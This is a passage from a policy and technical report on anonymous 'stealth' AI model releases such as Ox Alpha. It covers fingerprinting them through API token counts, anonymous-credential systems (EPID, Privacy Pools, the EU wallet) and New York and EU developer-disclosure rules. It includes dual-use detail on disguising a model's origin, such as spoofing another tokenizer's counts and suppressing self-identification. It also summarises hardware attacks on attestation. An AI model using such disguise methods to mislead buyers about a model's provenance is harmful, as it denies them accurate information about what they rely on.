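Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March. According to Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, it had processed more than 160 billion tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) by that Sunday, before any company had claimed it. 凤凰网's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) recounts that Xiaomi later claimed Hunter Alpha and that Ant Group's Inclusion AI claimed another model, Elephant Alpha.

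Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August, was even more popular. Users sent it more than 340 million requests in a week, which put it first on OpenRouter, according to BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026). Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, called it "very impressive" (The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*).

Many people will use a model without knowing who made it, at least when it is free. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) makes stealth models free in exchange for users' content, so their popularity doesn't show that anyone would pay for one. Programmers can also switch to another model the next day, while a hospital supplier might need months. The licence bars users from submitting health information, so the hospital software firm couldn't test a stealth model on real patient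 files.

### What OpenRouter told users

OpenRouter said on its *Ox Alpha* page that it only passed requests on to an anonymous provider, which would keep users' prompts and the model's answers but wouldn't train on them. But SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) pointed out that OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews did allow training. OpenCode, a coding tool that offered the same model, promised that the provider would keep nothing. Because the developer was unnamed, users couldn't ask it which version was true.

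The terms also vary by model. Hunter Alpha's provider logged everything and reserved the right to use it to improve the model. Crouton Alpha joined OpenRouter's *Stealth* page on 3 November and was still anonymous five days later. Its provider may keep prompts and answers but doesn't train on them.

Like the broker in the earlier examples, OpenRouter knows who the providers are and withholds their names on request. But it doesn't give users any evidence that a provider is on an official list, or absent from one. That mattered with Ox Alpha, because the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu, the model's developer, on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts American exports to listed companies. An American firm that sent its code to Ox Alpha couldn't have learned this from OpenRouter. It could have asked for a proof that the developer wasn't on the list, like the proofs described earlier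 for lists of banned developers, but Zhipu couldn't have supplied one.

### An audit of Ox Alpha

In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Yisen Xi, an independent researcher in Beijing, counts 20 stealth releases from nine vendors in 2025 and 2026. He also describes a method for identifying such models using only their public listings and ordinary API requests:

1. Find an archived copy of the model's listing from its launch, because the settings may change later.
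2. Look for models in the platform's catalogue with the same settings.
3. Send the same texts to the anonymous model and to each candidate, and compare the token counts that the API reports.
4. Check the result against the model's behaviour, such as its error messages and the kinds of input it accepts.

If the evidence is too weak, the auditor should decline to name a developer.

Xi compared Ox Alpha with the 422 entries in OpenRouter's catalogue on 23 August. Only 48 had the same context window as Ox Alpha, 1,048,576 tokens (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Six of those also had the same maximum answer length, and three of the six had the same reasoning settings. Only one of the three accepted text, images and video.

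Xi narrowed 422 entries to one, but that last entry appears to have been Ox Alpha's own. Xi elsewhere lists the three entries left before the final step as Ox Alpha, GLM-5.3 and "glm-latest", and GLM-5.3's listing didn't mention video. The filtering was still informative because the only other entries with the same limits and reasoning settings belonged to Zhipu. Xi took the group of six into the next test to avoid discarding the right developer too early.

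### Why the token counts differ by exactly 75

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different model families usually have different ones. APIs report how many tokens each prompt contains because customers normally pay by the token. For every text that Xi used in the comparison, Ox Alpha reported exactly 75 more tokens than GLM-5.3. He got the same difference when he repeated four of the prompts on the named model after Zhipu had released it. Three of them were:

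| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |
| Long text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |

The extra tokens come from hidden instructions that the operator puts in front of every prompt. Suppose the user's text *u* contains *T*(*u*) tokens, and the hidden instructions add *a* tokens on Ox Alpha and *b* on GLM. If both use the same tokenizer, the difference between the two reported counts is

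(*a* + *T*(*u*)) − (*b* + *T*(*u*)) = *a* − *b*

The user's text cancels out, so the difference is the same for a short question and a long document. This assumes that the tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, that a fixed marker separates the hidden instructions from the user's text, and that the API reports accurate token counts.

If two models use different tokenizers, the user's text doesn't cancel out of the difference between their token counts. If one tokenizer produces 3% more tokens than the other, a 20-token question may show no difference after rounding, but a 2,000-token document will show a difference of about 60 tokens. Short prompts can therefore make unrelated models look alike.

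Xi found three such false matches. On short questions, Step-3.7-Flash differed from Ox Alpha by a constant 75 tokens, as GLM did. Hy3 differed by 72 and Kimi K3 by 2 or 4. On 20 prompts of varying length, the differences ranged from 69 to 77 for Step, 68 to 77 for Hy3 and −1 to 5 for Kimi, but stayed at 75 for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. An auditor who relied on short prompts and tolerated small variations would have accepted five models, three of them wrongly.

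A constant difference is strong evidence, but not proof, of a shared tokenizer, and it can't distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3. Xi used the catalogue settings to tell them apart and concluded on 23 August that Ox Alpha belonged to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026) reports that Zhipu confirmed this three days later. Xi hadn't predicted that it would be the Flash version.

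Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to say who made it, but got no credible answer. After Zhipu released the same model under its own name, it readily identified itself as GLM.

### How long the secret lasted

The developer Ben Davis made the connection before Xi. He published a test on 21 August, one day after the launch, and wrote that he was "99%" sure the model was a GLM. 李 reports in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* that Davis found the same fixed difference of 75 tokens across 25 prompts. On four test videos, Ox Alpha also used exactly as many tokens as an existing Zhipu model, GLM-5V-Turbo. Another developer's tool matched Ox Alpha to GLM-5.3 on six of nine probes, including all four token counts.

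Some testers suspected Xiaomi instead, and one analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft. A reader who couldn't judge between these claims would have been unsure until Zhipu identified itself, but anyone who followed the best evidence had the right name within about a day.

Guesses about Hunter Alpha were less accurate. Many developers thought it was the next DeepSeek model, partly because its size and context window matched rumours. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer who analysed it, told Reuters that how it reasoned was probably the strongest signal, because "reasoning style is hard to disguise". Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmarks, looked at token-related behaviour and the model's architecture and correctly concluded that it probably wasn't DeepSeek's. One case doesn't settle which evidence is better, but it fits the Ox Alpha results, where a test of the model's knowledge had pointed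 to the older GLM-5.

Ox Alpha is the only anonymous model for which Xi carried out the full method and a developer later confirmed the answer. Xi now recommends publishing a commitment to the conclusion, but he didn't do so at the time, so only his own records show when he reached it. This matters little because Davis's test and press reports had already linked the model to GLM before Zhipu confirmed it.

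For ten earlier releases, Xi compared the settings in each stealth listing with the official specifications of the model it turned out to be. Seven matched exactly, two differed by less than 1%, one matched partly, and none pointed to a different vendor. This shows that stealth listings are usually accurate, but not that Xi could have identified the models, since most of the listings had already revealed their names.

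Some models stay anonymous. Big Pickle, on OpenCode's platform, was still unidentified after more than eight months. Xi suspects it is an older GLM model, but he has low to medium confidence because he couldn't get token counts from that platform. He also declined to name the developer of a model called Aurora, whose context window of 128,000 tokens was too common to help identify it.

Stealth launches may make anonymity look more fragile than it has to be, because these developers eventually want credit and have little reason to hide well. But OpenRouter did try to disguise an OpenAI model in 2025. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenRouter's staff spent a day changing message identifiers and the format of error messages. Experts still recognized the model from its tokenization and the way it called tools. The staff had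 expected this and only wanted enough secrecy for a two-week trial. Two weeks might be enough for an unbiased evaluation, but not for vendors like the two in the Stockholm study.

### Measuring anonymity in bits

Bits measure how uncertain an observer is about the developer's identity. With *n* equally likely developers, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits, so a register of twelve gives about 3.6 bits. If the model's settings and token counts rule out all but two developers, the uncertainty falls by about 2.6 bits, to 1 bit.

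Usually the evidence makes some developers more likely than others without ruling any out. If developer *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the remaining uncertainty is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If Davis was right to be 99% sure about Zhipu, and the remaining 1% was spread evenly over eleven other developers, the formula gives about 0.12 bits. The anonymity set still contains all twelve developers, but Zhipu is much worse hidden than if it were one of only two equally likely developers.

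Even a perfect proof of membership can't restore anonymity that the model's behaviour has already removed, and it can reduce what remains. Suppose the tokenizer narrows the candidates to the developer of an open model and a company that fine-tuned it, both equally likely. If only the original developer is on the register, a valid proof of membership identifies it, even though the cryptography works as intended.

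A developer also can't count on its customers lacking the skill or money to investigate. Xi estimates that a full audit takes about a hundred requests and costs at most a few cents. One person can do it and publish the answer.

### Whether open weights make it worse

Fingerprinting doesn't require open weights. Xi got his token counts from APIs, and the OpenAI model that experts recognized in 2025 was closed. An investigator does need another product from the same developer to compare with. A new company with no public models would be harder to identify directly, but an investigator could still identify it by ruling out everyone else on a short register.

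Open weights allow closer comparisons, because anyone can run the model's tokenizer locally instead of relying on the token counts that an API reports. The risk of identifying the developer grows if it later publishes the same model under its own name, as Zhipu did with Ox Alpha (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)). A commitment to the model hash doesn't protect the developer's anonymity in that case, because a customer who has the weights can compare them with the public copy.

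Even before such a release, a customer who receives the weights can read the tokenizer's whole vocabulary and the number and size of the model's layers. A developer that wants to stay anonymous should therefore offer its model through an API instead of handing over the files. The hospital firm would then have to rely on hardware attestation, which can also reveal identifying information. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports Z.ai's announcement that Chinese-made chips handled every request to Ox Alpha during the test. If those chips had signed an attestation, the manufacturer's certificate would have pointed to a Chinese provider.

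Open weights can also help a developer hide, because other companies can build on them. In the Composer 2 case, a tokenizer test would probably have pointed to Moonshot, not to Cursor. The person who built the tool that matched Ox Alpha to GLM-5.3 warned that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity" (SiliconANGLE). A company that modifies a popular open model may share its fingerprint with dozens of others, while a developer that trains its own model and tokenizer is easier to identify.

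### What a developer would have to standardise

To stay hidden, all registered developers would have to make their services look alike. If only two of the twelve adopted a common format, the format would narrow the candidates to those two.

| What can reveal the developer | Example | Possible common standard |
|---|---|---|
| Context window, answer length and input types | Only 6 of 422 entries shared Ox Alpha's two length limits | A few fixed limits and sets of input types |
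| Token counts | The constant difference of 75 | Counts from one agreed tokenizer, or billing by character |
| Error messages, identifiers and tool calls | OpenAI's 2025 preview | One format that the broker imposes on every model |
| Video handling | Ox Alpha's video token counts matched GLM-5V-Turbo's | A flat price per second of video |
| Answers about the model's origin | Hunter Alpha described itself as a Chinese model | The same refusal from every model |
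| Writing and reasoning style | Davis's count of emoji in Ox Alpha's answers | Probably none that is practical |

A broker could handle most of this. Hiding the token counts is most urgent, and one of Xi's experiments suggests that it would help. He set up a service that ran Kimi but reported the token counts of GLM-5.3, and the tokenizer test accepted it as GLM. The disguise failed only because the model, when asked, answered that it was Kimi. Ox Alpha's operator had already shown that such answers can be suppressed, so a developer that also disguised its token counts might well escape Xi's method. But imitating a rival's counts would cast suspicion on the rival, so it would be fairer to report counts from an agreed tokenizer.

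Style is harder to change. A broker could have a second model rewrite every answer, but that would add cost and delay, and a rewritten summary of a patient's file might contain new mistakes. Other standards would remove features that customers want. For example, Ox Alpha's million-token context window helped to identify it but was also one of the main reasons to try it.

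## What earlier anonymous-membership systems show in use

Cryptographers designed most anonymous membership proofs for large groups. The three systems below hide the identity of a chip, a bank-like deposit or a citizen, and two of them have been running long enough for problems to appear.

### Chips that prove they are genuine

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most modern computers, can sign a statement about the software its computer is running. A bank that receives the statement wants to know that a genuine chip signed it, but if every chip used its own certified key, websites could track the computer by comparing keys. In an early remedy, a trusted office swapped each chip's permanent key for a temporary one, but the office could still link the two.

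In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which keeps the chip anonymous even if the issuer and the bank pool their records. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The chip picks a secret number *f* and uses a key installed at the factory to show the issuer, often its manufacturer, that it is genuine.
2. The issuer signs *f* without seeing it, as the registrar did in anonymous signing.
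3. To sign a statement, the chip takes a number *B*, called the base, and sends *K* = *B*<sup>*f*</sup>. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has signed the same *f*.

The value *K* serves as a pseudonym. If the chip picks a new random base each time, nobody can link its signatures. A bank can instead require a base computed from the bank's own name. The bank then sees the same *K* whenever the chip returns, but can't match it to the pseudonym that another bank sees.

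Slamanig calls DAA and EPID, Intel's version of it, the largest real-world deployments of technology related to anonymous credentials, with billions of devices. That figure counts chips that can make such proofs, and probably far fewer actually do. WebAuthn, the standard for logging in to websites with a security key, offered DAA as an option in its first version and dropped it from the second.

### Revoking a chip that nobody can name

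If someone extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, verifiers can blacklist it. In a toy system that works modulo 23, a chip with the secret 7 sends 4<sup>7</sup> mod 23 = 8 for the base 4. A verifier that has blacklisted 7 does the same calculation, gets 8 and rejects the signature.

This doesn't help against a thief who keeps the secret private. A verifier that uses a fixed base may notice the same pseudonym appearing from a thousand places at once, but it can block that pseudonym only on its own service. EPID therefore added a blacklist of signatures. Suppose someone misuses the same chip with the base 9, which gives the pseudonym 9<sup>7</sup> mod 23 = 4. Intel lists the pair (9, 4), and from then on every chip has to prove in zero knowledge that its own secret doesn't turn 9 into 4. A chip with the secret 5 gets 8, so it passes. The misused chip can't pass, even though nobody knows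 which chip it is.

In EPID, a chip must give an extra proof for every signature on the revocation list. EPID also sorts chips into groups that can hold a million or more, and Intel can revoke a whole group at once if it loses control of the group's issuing key.

### Extracted keys and a discontinued service

In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that read protected memory inside Intel's processors and extracted an EPID key. Anyone who held the key could run a fake enclave on an ordinary computer and convince distant users that their data was safe there. The researchers pointed out that one extracted key was enough to damage trust in every machine, because the signatures couldn't be traced to the compromised one. In 2020 another team extracted keys with an attack called SGAxe.

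Intel repaired this without relying on the blacklists. It corrected the processors' built-in software and gave updated chips new keys, so in effect every chip had to join again. Its verification service flagged chips that hadn't updated.

Intel then retired the scheme for a different reason. Its newer server processors support only attestation with ordinary ECDSA signatures, and each machine has its own certified key. Intel said data-centre customers had moved away from EPID because the alternative gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. They had little use for anonymity, since a company checking its own servers already knows whose they are.

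EPID verification relied on an online service run by Intel, which Intel discontinued on 2 April 2025. After that, outsiders could no longer verify a chip that supported only EPID, even if it was genuine. A register of AI developers should avoid this dependence. The either-or proofs described earlier avoid it because anyone with the list of keys can check them offline.

ECDSA attestation hasn't ended the attacks. Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* (October 2025) that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue had extended an earlier physical attack to servers with current DDR5 memory. They place a device between the processor and its memory and work out the data from repeated patterns in the encrypted traffic. This weakens the case for relying on attestation when renting a model, because the provider owns the servers and could attach such a device without the resources of a state.

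### Tornado Cash

Payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, are public. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, let users hide the link between the address that sent money and the address that received it. They deposited a fixed amount into a common pool and later withdrew it to a new address, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that one of the deposits was theirs without revealing which. Nobody checked who was depositing, so thieves could hide among honest users.

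The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allows the Treasury to block property, and the court held that a program nobody owns or can change isn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

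Prosecutors charged three of the software's developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The third developer, Roman Semenov, was still at large when Storm was convicted.

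The argument that defeated the sanctions would not help an anonymous AI developer, because a company owns the model, sells it and can change it. The prosecutions are more relevant because they show that people who build an anonymity service can face trial for what its users do with it. That should concern a broker that sells unnamed models without checking where they come from.

### Privacy Pools

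In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, and four co-authors proposed a way for honest users to separate themselves from criminals without giving up their privacy. One of the four was Jacob Illum of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for investigators, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). The company 0xbow launched the resulting system, Privacy Pools, in March 2025, the same month the Treasury lifted its sanctions.

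Drawing on L2BEAT's *Privacy Pools*, a technical assessment of the system, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The user sends money to the pool with a commitment to some secret values. The user's address and the amount are public.
2. 0xbow screens the address, usually within hours. If it approves, it adds the deposit to a public list and posts the top hash of the list's Merkle tree on Ethereum.
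3. To withdraw, the user proves in zero knowledge that they know the secrets behind a deposit in the pool and that this deposit is on the latest approved list. A one-time serial number prevents them from spending it twice.
4. A third party called a relayer submits the proof for a fee, so the user's own account doesn't appear.

An observer sees who deposited and who received money, but not which deposit funded which withdrawal. A user can still reveal the connection, for instance by depositing an unusual amount and later withdrawing the same amount.

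0xbow removes a bad deposit by publishing a new list without it. The owner can always return the money publicly to the address it came from, a step the protocol calls "ragequit". Someone wrongly accused therefore loses only privacy, which makes it easier to remove suspect deposits quickly.

Use is modest. L2BEAT counts about 7,830 deposits worth $29.8 million in total, of which $9.4 million remains in the pools. Each of 14 currencies has its own pool. The pools all use the same mathematics, but a withdrawal is hidden only among the users of its own pool. The pool for ether, Ethereum's own currency, has received 6,220 deposits, while the pool for DAI has received eight and the one for wrapped bitcoin six. A withdrawal from either of these two small pools is therefore hidden among fewer candidates than a register of frontier developers might offer.

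### When the list's operator makes a mistake

0xbow can publish a new list at any time without notice, and users have to make their proofs against it. L2BEAT warns that 0xbow could publish a list with only one deposit on it, so that the next valid withdrawal would identify that deposit's owner. This is the attack described earlier in which a dishonest verifier accepts only one developer. The website wouldn't warn the user, because the anonymity set size it displays comes from 0xbow's own feed instead of the list used in the proof.

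There is no sign that 0xbow has done this to anyone, but its control of the list has already caused trouble. On 11 March 2026 it posted a hash that matched no deposit, which blocked every private withdrawal for two hours. The same day it revoked its approval of every deposit of the currency fxUSD. Their owners could make only public withdrawals for 13 days.

The Block's *0xbow raises $3.5 million seed round for Ethereum Foundation-backed Privacy Pools project* quotes the claim that the design provides "both privacy and accountability". That seems accurate for depositors. The operator is much less accountable, though everyone can see each list it publishes.

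### The European wallet

A 2024 regulation requires every EU member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds documents such as an identity card or driving licence. The wallet must enable techniques that "ensure unlinkability" wherever users don't have to identify themselves.

The planned design didn't provide much unlinkability. In the version that cryptographers reviewed in 2024, which Slamanig describes, the issuer hashes each fact about a person together with a random number called a salt, then signs the list of hashes. To prove her age, Alice shows her date of birth with its salt, the other hashes and the signature. The shop can't read the other facts, but it sees the same signature each time she comes back, and so does every other shop, so they can link her visits.

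Each person's wallet holds a batch of credentials that are each used once, so different shops see different signatures. But the issuer has seen every signature and can identify the person if a shop passes one on. Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, add that batches burden both issuers, which have to keep producing credentials, and wallets, which have to manage many keys.

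The one advantage is that removing someone is easy. Issuers can make credentials valid for a day or less and stop renewing that person's, or publish a list of cancelled credentials. Slamanig points out that frequent renewal itself weakens privacy, because a person who fetches a credential just before using it is easy to pick out by timing.

The European Commission's wallet team invited cryptographers to comment, and sixteen of them recommended anonymous credentials based on BBS signatures. However, to stop people from copying credentials, the wallet ties each one to a key in the phone's secure chip, and those chips support ECDSA but not BBS. In July 2024, the cryptographers' *Follow-up to Cryptographers’ Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) discussed this problem. It noted that earlier identity schemes had failed because citizens wouldn't buy secure hardware, but that many people now own phones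 that include it.

National authorities disagree about zero-knowledge proofs. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), in its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, recommends considering them as the default for every transaction. The German interior ministry (BMI) leaves them out of its proposal, *Privacy and Security*, partly because the EU's chosen credential formats don't support them. In *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, Moro thinks the delay is due more to existing infrastructure of this kind than to hostility to privacy. That seems right, since the law itself calls for unlinkability.

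### Zero-knowledge options for a second version

By 2026 there were several ways around the hardware problem. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, give rough estimates of the time and proof size for each:

| Issuer signs with | Phone signs with | Time and size | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A scheme suited to such proofs | 10 ms, 1 kB | Simplest and fastest, but phones' secure chips don't support it |
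| BBS | ECDSA, with specialised proofs | 350 ms, 125 kB | Fairly simple |
| BBS | ECDSA, with a small general-purpose proof | 350 ms, 1.5 kB | Short proofs |
| ECDSA | ECDSA, with a large general-purpose proof | 400 ms, 300 kB | Issuers change nothing |

Bormann and Lehmann report that the EU is considering both BBS with ECDSA phones and the all-ECDSA approach for a second version of the wallet, and that ETSI, a European standards body, is working on standards for both. Any of these approaches would be fast enough for someone buying wine.

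These options hide Alice but not the country that issued her credential, which is probably her own. To hide the country too, Flamini and colleagues propose the two 2026 schemes for BBS credentials described earlier. The first is meant for short lists of issuers, such as the member states, because its proofs grow with the list. A proof for 64 issuers takes less than 5 kilobytes. The second keeps proofs the same size and is meant for lists of thousands of universities, but a third party has to certify the issuers' keys. The first scheme would suit a register of AI developers almost unchanged.

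Issuer hiding won't be in the first wallets, because it doesn't work with one-time credentials built on salted hashes. Google's wallet already uses zero-knowledge proofs with ECDSA credentials, and in June 2025 Matteo Frigo, a Google engineer, wrote that hiding the issuer "may be necessary" for some threats. Google hadn't implemented the scheme he was discussing, which would have to read the issuer's certificate inside the proof, and he expected that to add noticeable overhead.

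Flamini and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles to anonymous credentials are solved and that standards are on the way. They helped design the solutions, which may make them optimistic, and solutions can take years to reach phones. Even the basic wallet is late, and a Latvian official said in early December 2026 that practically no country would meet the 24 December deadline (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)). Digital rights groups warn that the wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). For now, the wallet provides evidence about designing such a system under political and technical constraints, but not about how well one holds up in use.

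### From millions of members to a few dozen

The three systems differ greatly in how much uncertainty they can create about a member's identity. The table gives this uncertainty in bits, using the earlier measure, and assumes that all candidates are equally likely.

| What the system hides | Candidates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A resident of the EU | About 450 million | 28.7 bits |
| A chip in an EPID group | 1 million | 19.9 bits |
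| An ether deposit in Privacy Pools | At most 6,220 | 12.6 bits |
| A developer on a register of 50 | 50 | 5.6 bits |
| The country that issued a wallet credential | 27 | 4.8 bits |
| A developer on a register of 12 | 12 | 3.6 bits |

A register of developers has about as many entries as a list of countries, so the closest comparison is issuer hiding in the wallet, which hides the country that issued a credential. But a hospital that correctly guesses the developer has fully identified it, while a shop that correctly guesses "Germany" has only narrowed the customer down to one of 80 million people.

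Waiting also protects a frontier developer's anonymity less than a Privacy Pools user's. A user who leaves money in the ether pool for a month has around 400 new deposits to hide among. A developer that waits a year might have one or two new companies, if any.

The difference in size matters most for EPID's blacklist of signatures. Among a million chips, the blacklist can exclude the chip that made a signature without identifying it, because nobody can question a million owners. Suppose twelve developers put a similar pseudonym on each model, like the tags suggested earlier for detecting stolen keys. After an accident, the regulator could ask each company to prove that the pseudonym isn't its own. Only the model's developer would be unable to do so, so the regulator could identify it without an opener. The innocent companies would have good reason to cooperate. Regulators may welcome this,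 but developers who join such a scheme could be exposed even if nobody breaks its cryptography.

Without pseudonyms, none of the twelve companies could clear itself of suspicion. They could, however, renew all their keys in an afternoon. When Intel renewed its keys after Foreshadow, it had to wait for the owners of millions of computers to install an update.

An AI register would mostly avoid the wallet's hardware problem. Europe can't replace the secure chips in hundreds of millions of phones to support a new signature scheme, but a company that spends $100 million on a training run can buy whatever signing device the register requires. Official approval of the cryptography could still take years. Wallets for national identity cards can use only schemes on an EU list of agreed mechanisms, and a government might well apply a similar rule to an AI register.

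Privacy Pools offers the most useful warning, because its operator has the same power over the list that a registrar would have. A registrar that could change the list without notice could shrink it until a proof identified the developer, or block every sale by publishing a faulty list. Requiring a week's notice for each change would prevent both, but it would keep a dangerous developer on the list for another week. A better rule would allow immediate removals but have the developers' software refuse to make a proof against any list of fewer than, say, ten companies. With only twelve companies on the register, though, the third removal would stop all anonymous sales until another company joined.

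The public exit could carry over too. A developer that the registrar has removed could keep supplying existing customers for a time if it told them its name. Hospitals wouldn't suddenly lose a working system, and they could decide whether they still wanted it.

Intel's experience raises a doubt about demand for anonymous proofs of origin. Its large customers gave up anonymous attestation because they cared more about control, and hospital suppliers may feel the same about a model they depend on. Anonymity also suits chips and citizens better than developers, because a verifier rarely needs to deal with a particular chip or citizen again, while a hospital that buys a model will want updates, support and someone to call when it fails.

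## What the law asks developers to disclose

New York is about to publish a real version of the register that this report has so far treated as hypothetical. Other governments already require developers to identify themselves in various ways. No legislature seems to have considered anonymous proofs, so applying these rules to them would take some interpretation.

### New York's list of developers

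From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

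The statement gives every name under which the company does business, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The regulator publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details.

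Filing the statement registers a developer but doesn't accredit it. The statement contains nothing about safety, and section 1428 includes no step at which an official accepts or rejects a developer. Other parts of the law require large developers to publish a safety framework and send the regulator regular summaries of certain risk assessments, but a developer doesn't have to pass a test to get on the list. A proof of membership would show the hospital software firm that New York knows who owns the developer, but not that anyone had judged the model fit for use.

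The list is also new. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and hasn't said who has registered. The office that runs it got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

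The main thing missing for anonymous proofs is a public key for each developer. The office could probably require one by regulation, without a new law, because section 1428 lets it decide the form of the statement and what else it must contain. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, also describes the office's rulemaking power as broad.

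### Who would be missing from the list

The two thresholds will keep the list short, which is bad for anonymity, and will leave out some models that buyers worry about. Composer 2 is probably one of them. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at six operations per active weight per token. Kimi K2.5, its base model, uses 32 billion weights at a time, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens:

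6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (30 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

If that was a quarter of the total, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than a quarter of New York's threshold. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than four for the law to cover the model.

Brokers will be missing from the register too. According to DWT, companies that only use, license or host other developers' models don't count as frontier developers. A company like OpenRouter could therefore sell unnamed models in New York without registering, unless it also trained its own frontier model.

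### Selling a reported model under a codename

A developer can't stay anonymous to the state or release a frontier model in secret. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report on its website. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer, among other things. The developer may redact trade secrets if it justifies doing so and keeps the full version for five years, but redaction can hardly hide its name when the report is on its own website.

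The law may still allow a developer to hide its name from a particular customer. Suppose a developer publishes the report for its latest model, and a broker sells the same model to the hospital software firm under a codename. The state knows who the developer is and the public can read the report, but none of the provisions described here requires anyone to tell the firm which report belongs to the model it bought.

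Here, an anonymous proof could show the firm that one of the listed developers had signed the model. The firm would also want to know that the model had a published report, so the office could keep a second list, with model hashes but no names. The office would have to add hashes in batches, because a hash that appeared on the day of a famous launch would identify the developer.

### California's public reports

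California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says New York borrowed its language on safety frameworks and transparency reports from this law. California's developers therefore identify themselves to the public in much the same way, but the state keeps no register. Someone could compile a list from the published frameworks, but anyone relying on a proof based on that list would have to trust whoever compiled it.

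Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York exempts these reports from its public records law, and its annual summaries will cover incidents only in anonymous, combined form. The regulator still knows the developers' names, even though the legislature chose to keep them from the public.

Stealth launches may fall outside California's definition of deployment, which excludes models that a developer provides mainly for development or evaluation. A developer could argue that a free two-week preview is an evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a preview as heavily used as Ox Alpha.

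Illinois will have a law of its own from 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### The EU's list of models

The EU's AI Act requires a public list of models instead of developers. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. By the estimate above, Composer 2 would be above the EU threshold and Kimi K2.5 below it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

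Even a complete list would work poorly as a register. Proof that a model is on the list would mean that the Commission considers the model risky, which a hospital could easily mistake for a recommendation. It might not even mean that the developer had cooperated, because the Commission can add a model on its own initiative, including one that the developer failed to report.

### The Model Documentation Form

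Below the systemic-risk threshold, Article 53 still requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation. Some of it is for the authorities and some is for firms that build the model into their own products. The *Model Documentation Form*, which belongs to a voluntary code of practice, sets out who gets which details:

| Item on the form | AI Office (part of the Commission) | National authorities | Firms that build on the model |
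|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any base models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of weights | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash | Yes | Yes | No |

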